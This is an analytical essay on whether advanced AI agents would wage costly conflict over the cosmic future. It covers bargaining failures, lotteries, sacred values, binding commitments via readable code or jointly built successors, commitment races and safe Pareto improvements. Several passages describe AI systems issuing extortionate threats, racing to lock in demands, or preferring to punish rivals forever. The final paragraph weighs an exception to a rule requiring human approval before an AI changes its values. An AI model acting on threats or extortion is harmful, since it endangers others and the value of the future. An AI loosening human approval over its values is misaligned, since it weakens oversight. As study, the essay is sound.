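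Other all-or-nothing goals do not depend on physics. Forethought suggests that someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If two agents each care only about having more than the other, no division can satisfy both. Forethought also expects that, if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will serve the preferences that are hardest to satiate. These could include preferences with increasing returns, which might therefore matter more in the far future than they do now.

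Fearon compares a leader who likes this kind of risk to a compulsive gambler, who will accept a series of bets that will probably end in ruin. An agent whose utility is the square of its resources would always take a fair bet to double its holdings or lose them all. After ten such bets, it would have one chance in 1,024 of still owning anything. Most agents of this kind would ruin themselves if they could find enough others to bet with, but a lucky survivor could become very powerful.

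### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell argues that rivals could still make a deal over a completely indivisible stake. A war decides at random who gets the stake, and it harms both sides. The rivals could instead draw lots, with each side having the same chance of winning as in a war. If the odds are even and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake's value by fighting, each expects 0.4 of that value from a war and 0.5 from drawing lots.

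The argument also holds for real conflicts, which may involve many battles, threats and negotiations. Each side still has some overall probability of getting the stake, and a lottery can match those probabilities without the destruction.

A random draw also works for agents that like to gamble. Two brain-builders would each value an even draw at 0.5 and an even split at only 0.25, so they would prefer the draw even to a fair division that was certain to last. The draw restores the bargaining range by letting the rivals divide the chances of winning the stake instead of the stake itself.

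A lottery does not solve the problem of private information, because the rivals still have to agree roughly on p, the probability that one side would win a war. If they disagree about whether an untested weapon works, they will also disagree about what odds the lottery should give each side.

### Why the loser might still fight

Powell compares the draw to arbitration in a contract dispute. Both parties prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if their chances of winning are about the same either way. But arbitration helps only if the decision is binding, because otherwise the loser can still go to court.

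In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for an indivisible holy site. After the draw, the loser has no reason to concede unless something commits it to. In the example above, the loser gets nothing by conceding but expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by fighting. In general, it expects p − c from fighting, where p is now the loser's chance of winning a war and c is the cost of fighting.

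An even split of a divisible stake does not create this temptation, because a side that fought would give up a secure 0.5 for an expected 0.4. The loser of a draw has no share to give up. If both sides foresee that the loser will fight, each expects 0.4 from the draw, the same as from going to war at once, so they have no reason to hold the draw.

For this reason, Powell counts indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war. That reduces Fearon's three rationalist explanations to two, commitment problems and private information. Clifton lists the inability to randomise separately, since rivals might be able to keep promises but have no random draw that both trust. Advanced agents should find it easier to arrange such a draw than to guarantee that they will keep their promises, because cryptographers worked out decades ago how two people who distrust each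 other can toss a coin at a distance.

A Mafia family that lost a lottery for one contract had reason to accept the result, because it could hope to win the next and might be excluded from future draws if it fought. A side that lost a draw for the whole universe would not have that reason, because there would be no later draws.

### Draws that take away the power to fight

The loser will accept the result without any promise if p − c is below zero, meaning that its chance of winning a war is smaller than the share of the stake it would lose by fighting. In the earlier example of a well-defended galaxy, an attacker had a 5% chance of success and would lose a tenth of the stake by fighting, so it would do better to concede. A draw for galaxies could therefore hold without enforcement once the winner had settled and fortified them. The dangerous period would be between the draw and the winner's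 taking control of the launchers and weapons near home, while the loser could still fight on equal terms.

A simulated war would not remove this danger. It might predict the winner very accurately, but the loser would still have the same forces. The draw has to determine who controls the means of fighting as well as who owns the stake.

To do this, both sides could put their weapons and launch sites under the control of a jointly built system before the draw. The system would then hand everything to the winner, leaving the loser with nothing to fight with. Each side would have to trust the system and be sure the other had not hidden an arsenal (see the section on whether advanced agents could bind themselves to a deal).

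The rivals might also replace one large draw with many small ones. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of all weapons, and each starts with half. In each round they toss a fair coin, and the loser hands over 5% of all the weapons. They repeat this until one side has every weapon and takes the stake. Because the tosses are fair, each side's chance of ending up with every weapon always equals its current share.

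A side that loses the first toss can hand over the weapons and keep a 45% chance of getting the stake. If it fights instead, it has a 50% chance of winning but loses a tenth of the stake's value either way, so it expects only 40% of that value. Handing over the weapons is therefore better, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. The process would take 100 tosses on average.

This works as long as each transfer shifts the odds by less than a side would lose by fighting, for much the same reason that small shifts in power can be safe in Powell's account of preventive war. If a war would only delay settlement by a million years, the transfers would have to be so small that the rivals would need at least 25 million tosses. Like gradual transfers of territory, the method fails if power can't be divided into small enough amounts.

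### Building something both sides want

Some rivals could avoid having a loser. Two brain-builders might agree on a single brain that used all the available matter and had some of the experiences each values. If each thought this brain more than half as good as its own ideal, both would prefer it to an even draw over whose ideal gets built.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives an example of such a deal for agents with linear goals. Each person most wants simulations of themselves, but also values an imaginary good called consensium a thousandth as much. If everyone contributes to consensium, each person gets a million times as much of it. Everyone is then a thousand times better off, by their own standards, than if each had made simulations of themselves.

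Combining rival goals depends on finding something that all the rivals value. Forethought warns that this may be harder for two groups with similar interests than for groups that care about different things. Its example is two people who both want to devote resources to worship, but of different gods.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred when people treat it as a moral commitment that they should not trade for material gain. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested how people with such values respond to offers of compromise. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

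All the participants in the study opposed the compromises, but some rejected them no matter how much their people would benefit. The researchers called this group moral absolutists, and it included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to respond to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. A third saw only the basic compromise. Another third saw the same compromise with an added benefit, usually money. The rest saw the basic compromise, but with the other side also giving up something sacred to it, in a way meant to add no practical benefit. The table gives one deal from each survey.

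| Group | Basic compromise | Added money | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
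| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

In all three groups, the added benefits made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition to the deal. Settlers and students who were not absolutists responded in the opposite way, as a standard bargaining model would predict.

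Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. Students' odds of feeling intense anger and disgust at the deal fell by almost half. Refugees' odds of reporting joy at news of a suicide attack fell by a similar amount, and intense support for violence among settlers fell by three quarters. Greater trust does not seem to explain this, because the concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

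The experiment measured reactions to imaginary deals, so it cannot show how many absolutists would have rejected a real one. Later work supports the finding about money. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran write in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* that material offers often backfire, and *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off the most committed fighters could also backfire.

Even in this conflict, however, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* found 55 possible agreements, out of 256, that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both valued above the status quo. The most popular included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. A committed minority could still block such an agreement, but the result suggests that a conflict over sacred values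 can have a bargaining range.

### Is it rational to refuse?

Ginges and colleagues call it irrational to oppose a deal more when a benefit is added to it. That is right if people care only about what each side ends up with, since an extra billion dollars should not make the same division of land worse. But agents in Fearon's theory can have any goals, including goals about how a division comes about. A settler could regard giving up land for peace and selling it for money as different outcomes, and consistently prefer the first.

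Refusal can also be a bargaining tactic. Naming a price invites haggling, and responding to an offer with outrage may get better terms. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this tactic from real commitment. In earlier experiments, mostly with North American students, people gave up supposedly sacred values easily enough that some researchers called those values "pseudosacred".

For the group that forbids suffering minds everywhere, a completely sincere refusal to compromise would mean that a single such mind anywhere makes the whole future worthless. Any division that lets its rival create one is then worth nothing to the group, as in the last row of the first table, so it would rather fight with even a small chance of winning. But if the group wants as few suffering minds as possible, an agreement that prevents half of them is worth a great deal to it, and it can bargain like anyone else.

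Even under the strict version, the two sides could hold a lottery instead of fighting. The rival could offer the group a slightly better chance of getting its way than it would have in a war. The rival would accept slightly worse odds to avoid the damage of war, and the group would be more likely to prevent all suffering. The difficulty would again be getting the loser to accept the result.

The experiments suggest that many real absolutists are more flexible than this. They would not trade a sacred value for money, but they found a deal less offensive if their opponents also gave up something sacred. In 2006 the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could then talk about negotiating the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values* suggests several ways to overcome such obstacles by reframing them. Rivals over the cosmic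 future might similarly get further by acknowledging each other's deepest commitments than by offering more galaxies, and acknowledgement would use up none of the resources they were dividing.

Artificial agents could acquire similar attitudes from people. Clifton notes that an AI learning from human preferences might copy biases that make people more prone to conflict than they would want to be on reflection. In an extreme case, it might prefer to punish a rival forever rather than accept any settlement other than the one it wanted. Two such agents with different demands could not agree on any deal, even a lottery. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder versions would still narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

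## Whether advanced agents could bind themselves to a deal

Most of the failures in the earlier sections arise because someone would later break a promise. A rising power would demand more than it had agreed to, a gunslinger would shoot first, and the loser of a lottery would fight for the prize anyway. If agents could make promises they were unable to break, none of these would be a reason for war.

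Sufficiently advanced agents might be able to bind themselves to a deal. Governments find this hard because leaders change their minds, new leaders replace them, and outsiders cannot see what any of them intend. An artificial agent could let its rivals read the code that governs its behaviour, or build a machine that would carry out the deal whatever the agent later wanted. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could enable "iron-clad contracts" between groups that do not trust each other. If so, rivals advanced enough to settle other galaxies may no longer face commitment problems.

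In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä classifies the ways powerful AI systems might make credible commitments and describes practical problems with them. The strength of the objection depends on what each method requires.

### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

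*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the simplest peaceful program, which cooperates if the other side's program is identical to it and otherwise refuses. Such a program would solve the gunslingers' problem. In the earlier example with odds of 70% and 30%, attacking a peaceful rival brought 0.6, an even split 0.5 and a mutual attack 0.4. Suppose each side hands its weapons to a program that holds fire if the rival's program is identical and attacks otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both hold fire. If A instead submits a program that always attacks, B's program detects the difference and attacks too, so A gets 0.4 instead of 0.5.

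Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) summarise them in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, agents who can make such commitments can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could guarantee for itself. A rising power could submit a program that never demands more than half the stake, however strong it becomes. Its rival would then have no reason to launch a preventive attack.

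This works only if B reads the program that controls A's weapons, and if A cannot replace that program afterwards. B also has to know about every copy of A, including altered copies on disconnected machines that might start up later. A could run on hardware that a trusted outsider controls, but two rivals for the whole universe may have no outsider to trust. B must also be able to read the program before A can strike.

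A test for identical text is also fragile, because two peaceful programs that differ by a single comma would go to war. Programs that work out what the rival's code would do can tolerate such differences, but each side must then understand a mind that may be as complicated as its own. The folk theorems also don't determine which outcome the agents will choose. In the example, programs could enforce a split of 59 to 41 just as well as an even one.

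### A successor built by both sides

Rivals who could not make their own minds readable might design a new one together. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. The successor might pursue a weighted mix of their goals, maximising

w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B),

where w is the weight on A's goals and each side values having everything at 1.

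This rule suits rivals who care about different things, such as Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, because the successor would give each side what it values most. It works badly for rivals with linear goals who want the same galaxies for different purposes. If w is 0.51, every galaxy adds slightly more to the total when it goes to A, so the successor gives A all of them. If both sides instead valued a share at its square root, the same weight would give A about 52%. Rivals with linear goals would therefore need a treaty that fixed their shares directly, or one that used w as A's chance of winning a lottery.

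Both sides must also be able to check that the successor's design has no hidden loyalty to either of them. They must hand over enough power that neither could overthrow the successor, and do it together or in small steps, since whoever disarms first is exposed. The successor must then keep the same goal for as long as the treaty is meant to last.

The rivals could still fight over how much weight the successor gives to each side's values. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two agents negotiating over the values of such a successor. One insists on half, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their ability to build a perfectly loyal successor doesn't make these demands compatible.

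### A guard on every probe

A treaty between galaxies needs local enforcement, because nobody in another galaxy could respond to a violation in time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government limited to protecting people and property and enforcing contracts.

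The guard would keep overwhelming power in whatever colony the probe founded, but let the inhabitants govern themselves in most respects. It would stop them from sending out probes without a copy of the guard, breaking rules against wasteful racing, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some computers with blissful experiences, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. A guard in each place could check immediately whether both were keeping the deal. Without the guards, Earl could hardly tell from a distance what Andy's computers were doing, and if Andy cheated, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out.

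Distance makes a colony hard to conquer, which protects cheats as well as their victims. Under the proposal, a guard is already inside the colony and doesn't have to conquer it. But somebody must be able to impose this requirement on every launcher before the first probe leaves, so the proposal works only if the rivals have already settled who may launch from the solar system and on what terms.

The guards must also be almost perfectly reliable. If each of 10^21 star systems had a guard with one chance in 10^15 of failing, about a million guards would fail. Most of those failures might do only local damage, but a single one could do damage far beyond its own system if physics allows a weapon such as vacuum decay. Identical guards could all have the same fault. Using different designs would make it less likely that every guard fails, but more likely that at least one design is flawed. Forethought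 hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could make the guards reliable enough.

The deeper worry is that guards that worked would have to watch every place where somebody might build a superweapon, and could lock in a bad set of rules for ever. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards could enforce only a narrow code. It also suggests that the guards might switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies beyond each other's reach.

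### Why capability may not be enough

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in 2022 that highly capable agents could still end up in costly conflict. They held that, leaving aside a few implausible cases, rational agents enter conflicts that leave them all worse off only if they cannot or will not reveal private information, cannot commit to a peaceful settlement, cannot use a lottery to allocate an indivisible stake, or fail to coordinate on an available peaceful outcome.

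The list leaves out implausible cases. For example, an agent might submit a program that always attacks because it fears a rival that punishes conditional cooperators and spares unconditional attackers. The definition of rationality doesn't rule out such a belief, but it is hard to see why anyone would hold it.

The next premise supports much of the optimists' case. If agents can make conditional commitments and randomise, and have no secrets, the folk theorems guarantee that an efficient peaceful outcome exists. If they do have secrets, the conditional disclosure described in the section on private information can restore that outcome. It remains to show that agents might lack these abilities when they need them, or might fight despite having them.

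**Pressure to compete.** An agent might know how to build a more transparent successor but fall dangerously behind its rival while doing so. Suppose that becoming transparent would delay A's other work enough to reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. If B did the same, the odds would stay even and the two could then make a treaty. But A will not go first unless it can trust B to follow. They could instead become transparent in small steps, as the rivals in the lottery gave up their weapons a few at a time. This helps only if partial transparency already makes an agent somewhat more trustworthy.

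Clifton raises the possibility, without claiming that it is likely, that early AI systems will be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors, examine an opponent's mind or foresee the conflicts they will face. They would then be little better than people at making binding promises. Agents that saw this danger might hold back, but foresight is one of the abilities that might come late. People also built nuclear arsenals long before they had any way to make disarmament binding.

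**Limits on computation.** A vast civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on too many things for anyone to summarise. Its rival might have to run simulations that take a lot of computation to find out, and could not be sure that it had simulated the real civilisation. The objection is stronger here, because rivals do not need to understand everything about each other. A rough estimate of the odds is enough for a deal unless war would destroy very little. Rivals might also commit through something simpler than their own minds, such as a small controller attached to every weapon.

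Greater intelligence alone does not guarantee that agents could bind themselves to a deal, since an agent clever enough to find a new way to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Clifton warns that making commitments slightly more credible could encourage agents to make more threats and so increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment would eliminate some of its causes.

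The last part of the argument is the hardest for the optimist to answer. Even agents that can commit perfectly must still decide what to commit to, possibly before they know what others have chosen.

### Racing to make the first demand

Suppose A and B are dividing a stake worth 1, and each binds itself to a demand without seeing the other's. A greedy side demands 0.6, while a modest side will accept 0.4. If both are modest, they split the stake evenly, and if both are greedy, they fight. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

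| | B is modest | B is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| A is modest | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A is greedy | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side wants to be greedy if the other is modest and modest if the other is greedy. If neither knows what the other will do, each may choose at random. Let q be the probability that B is greedy. A expects 0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) from being modest and 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) from being greedy. These are equal when q is one quarter, and the same holds for B. In this mixed equilibrium, where both sides randomise, each is greedy a quarter of the time. Both are greedy, and so fight, in one case in sixteen. Each expects 0.475, compared with 0.5 from an even split.

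Neither side in this game has a secret, power does not shift, and every promise holds. Conflict happens because the promises are incompatible.

A could do better by visibly committing to demand 0.6, since B would then accept 0.4 rather than get 0.1. B could do the same, so each wants to commit first. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. He compares it to two drivers heading towards each other, where the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

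The race can be much more dangerous than the mixed equilibrium. Suppose A thinks B will be modest unless B has already committed to a greedy demand. A should then make a greedy commitment whenever it puts the chance that B has already committed below 25%. If both sides put that chance at 20%, both commit and a fight is certain. DiGiovanni gives a similar example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either can verify what the other has done.

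According to *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent gains the advantage of moving first if the other learns of its commitment before the other makes its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. Agents that can predict each other might therefore start racing to commit before they meet. Each would gain from learning more about the world before committing, but learning more also means finding out about commitments it will then have to respect.

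Good intentions may not prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One counts any demand for more than Nash's rule allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the best result it could hope for.

These rules can recommend very different divisions. Suppose A has linear goals, B would be fully satisfied with half of all galaxies, and a war would leave both with nothing. Nash's rule gives B half the galaxies. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives B only a third, because each side then gets two thirds of its best possible result. If B insists on half and A insists on two thirds, their demands add up to more than all the galaxies, and each sees the other as the bully.

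### Could clever agents avoid the race?

Making every demand conditional, so that A insists on 0.6 only until it discovers that B has done the same, may not prevent a conflict. If B expects A to retreat, B has more reason to make a high demand and stand by it. DiGiovanni points out that A may foresee this and keep its unconditional commitment. A compulsory delay before any commitment became binding would give both sides time to withdraw. But they would have to agree on the delay before either made a demand, and they could then race to exploit the end of it.

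Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to bargain, which Clifton lists among the promising approaches. An agent accepts an unfair offer often enough that a fight isn't certain, but not so often that the other side gains by making it. In the game above, suppose A thinks only an even split is fair and B demands 0.6. If A gives in slightly less than 80% of the time and fights otherwise, B expects slightly less than 0.5 and would have done better to ask for half. This deters a rival that knows A's policy before choosing its demand. A rival that bound itself earlier, expecting A to give in every time, will still cause a fight in at least one case in five.

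One objection is that people rarely ruin each other through rigid threats, which suggests that the danger might be small. Kokotajlo replies that an AI can change its own code, while people cannot simply decide to stay resolute for life. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and may not expect to meet enough other powerful agents for their reputations to matter. People also do make brutal threats where no authority restrains them. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to commit hastily would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not rely on it, and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

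*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, first took the optimistic view that an agent could escape a rival's influence by refusing to simulate the rival until after making its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends only the narrower hope that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

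There may be no uniquely rational demand for clever agents to discover. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, note that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different assumptions, or reason differently when they have limited time to compute, and greater intelligence would not make such agents agree. The power to make binding promises therefore cannot guarantee peace. This does not show that the agents will often clash, and the one-in-sixteen figure depends on these particular payoffs.

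### Threats against what a rival values

The power to commit also makes extortion easier. Suppose A could use 0.05 of the stake to do something B considers as bad as losing 0.3 of it. If A threatens to do this and B refuses to give in, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so B can ignore it. But if A has bound itself to carry it out, B does better to hand over anything up to 0.3. B might bind itself never to give in, which makes the threat pointless if A learns of it in time. If A learns too late, it carries out the threat and both lose.

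In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write that threats of this kind could undo the gains from compromise. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. An ordinary trade leaves both better off than if they had never met, but after this threat Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether or not he gives in.

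A few executed threats could do enormous harm, because some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Suppose that, by Bob's standards, a given amount of resources can do 20 times as much harm as good. If rivals spend just under 5% of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm cancels the good that all the other resources do. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that threats could matter even if nobody carried one out, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and so could lose most of their resources to those who are willing.

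How much threats matter depends on what is valuable. If value has an upper limit and harms do not weigh much more than benefits, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future remains likely even when some resources go to executed threats. They are much more pessimistic if harms weigh heavily, or if goods cannot compensate for them. They say they have not studied threats in depth and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them. They describe a way to lose most of the future's value but do not estimate how often agents would make such threats.

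The guards Forethought proposes could prevent some of this by forbidding extreme cruelty everywhere, so that no one could carry out a threat of it either. But an agent that expected to gain from such threats would have reason to reject the rule. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that such a system would be stable.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

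Even if rivals cannot be sure of avoiding incompatible demands, they might agree on what happens when their demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain or fight that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever each would otherwise have done. The agents do not have to agree on a fair division or predict who would win.

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or give it up, and can send either an army or only its leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so both send armies, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The payoffs with armies are the same as in the game of greedy and modest demands, apart from the scale.

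Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose choice it cannot predict. The countries could jointly change their instructions so that both representatives may send only leaders but must treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The representatives then face the same dilemma as before and should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, nobody dies, and each country does as well as if both had been modest. With the earlier numbers, a clash would give each side 0.5 instead of 0.1, raising each side's average from 0.475 to 0.5.

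Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option if an alternative is better no matter what the other representative does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise, a country that sent only its leader could face an army.

Advanced agents could similarly replace real war with a simulated one. In one version, they bargain as they would have anyway, but accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a rough historical precedent. As with lotteries, the loser must be unable to start a real war afterwards.

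Another version protects the victims of threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. An agent that has not yet been threatened adopts a surrogate goal, which is an extra aversion to something harmless. For example, Bob's AI might come to dislike simulations of clouds, and give in to threats to simulate clouds exactly as readily as to threats to mistreat animals. If simulating clouds is slightly easier for Alice than mistreating animals, she will threaten to simulate clouds instead. Bob is no easier to extort than before, and if Alice carries out the threat, no animals are mistreated.

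### What these improvements cannot do

Making conflict less harmful can encourage agents to risk it. The table shows what happens in the game of greedy and modest demands when a clash becomes less damaging. The middle columns give the results if both sides adjust to the change and behave alike, and the last column gives the results if each side is still greedy a quarter of the time.

| Payoff to each side from a clash | Chance that each is greedy | Chance of a clash | Average payoff to each | Average if demands do not change |
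|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 6% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% | 0.450 | 0.488 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0.400 | 0.494 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Removing half of the damage would leave both sides worse off if it led them to demand more. Removing all of it would be harmless here, but only because neither side can demand more than 0.6.

An agent should therefore join such a scheme only if its rival would make the same demands without it. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. It is hard to verify, because each side has to know what the other would have demanded if there had been no scheme.

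Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to avoid the waste without making a clash more attractive. In the game above, A and B would promise that if both were greedy, they would divide the stake peacefully, keeping 0.1 each and giving the remaining 0.8 to an outsider. They would sell the right to this payment in advance. A buyer who expected a clash in one case in sixteen would pay up to 0.05, so each side's average payoff would rise to 0.5 and neither would have a new reason to be greedy. Two rivals who owned everything would have no outsider to sell to, although two separate pairs of rivals could exchange such rights.

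Rivals may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and so recreate the problem they were trying to avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on random games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial answer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each agent acts through a program that makes its usual demands. If these clash, the programs propose less wasteful outcomes and accept one if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the game above, this would raise the payoff from a clash from 0.1 to at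 least 0.4. The proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to other programs, and do not expect rivals who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni thinks all three assumptions need more work.

### Binding before power shifts

A method of commitment has to exist before the shift in power that it is meant to make safe. In the earlier example of preventive attack, A would bind itself to an even split before its chance of winning rises, because B would otherwise attack. Afterwards, A has no reason to bind itself, so even a perfect method would be useless if it arrived one period late.

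B must also expect the method to arrive in time, or it will attack while it still can. Suppose A offers B the whole stake in the first period and, if binding becomes possible, half of it from then on. If the stake's whole future is worth 10, waiting is worth 5.5 to B if the method arrives and 1.9 if it does not. An immediate war is worth 4, so B should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 58% chance that A will be able to bind itself before the shift.

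Commitment races give agents a reason to be careful about what they bind themselves to so early. An agent that commits to a share before meeting its rival may cause the war it wanted to avoid. Committing to a way of inspecting weapons still leaves the shares open to negotiation. Agents may need to adopt surrogate goals, which give threats a harmless target, before they commit to anything else. If an agent settles its demands first, its rival may suspect that it made them because it knew it would have less to lose.

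Early mistakes could also rule out later solutions. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against losing control of it. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by writing a narrow exception into the rule.
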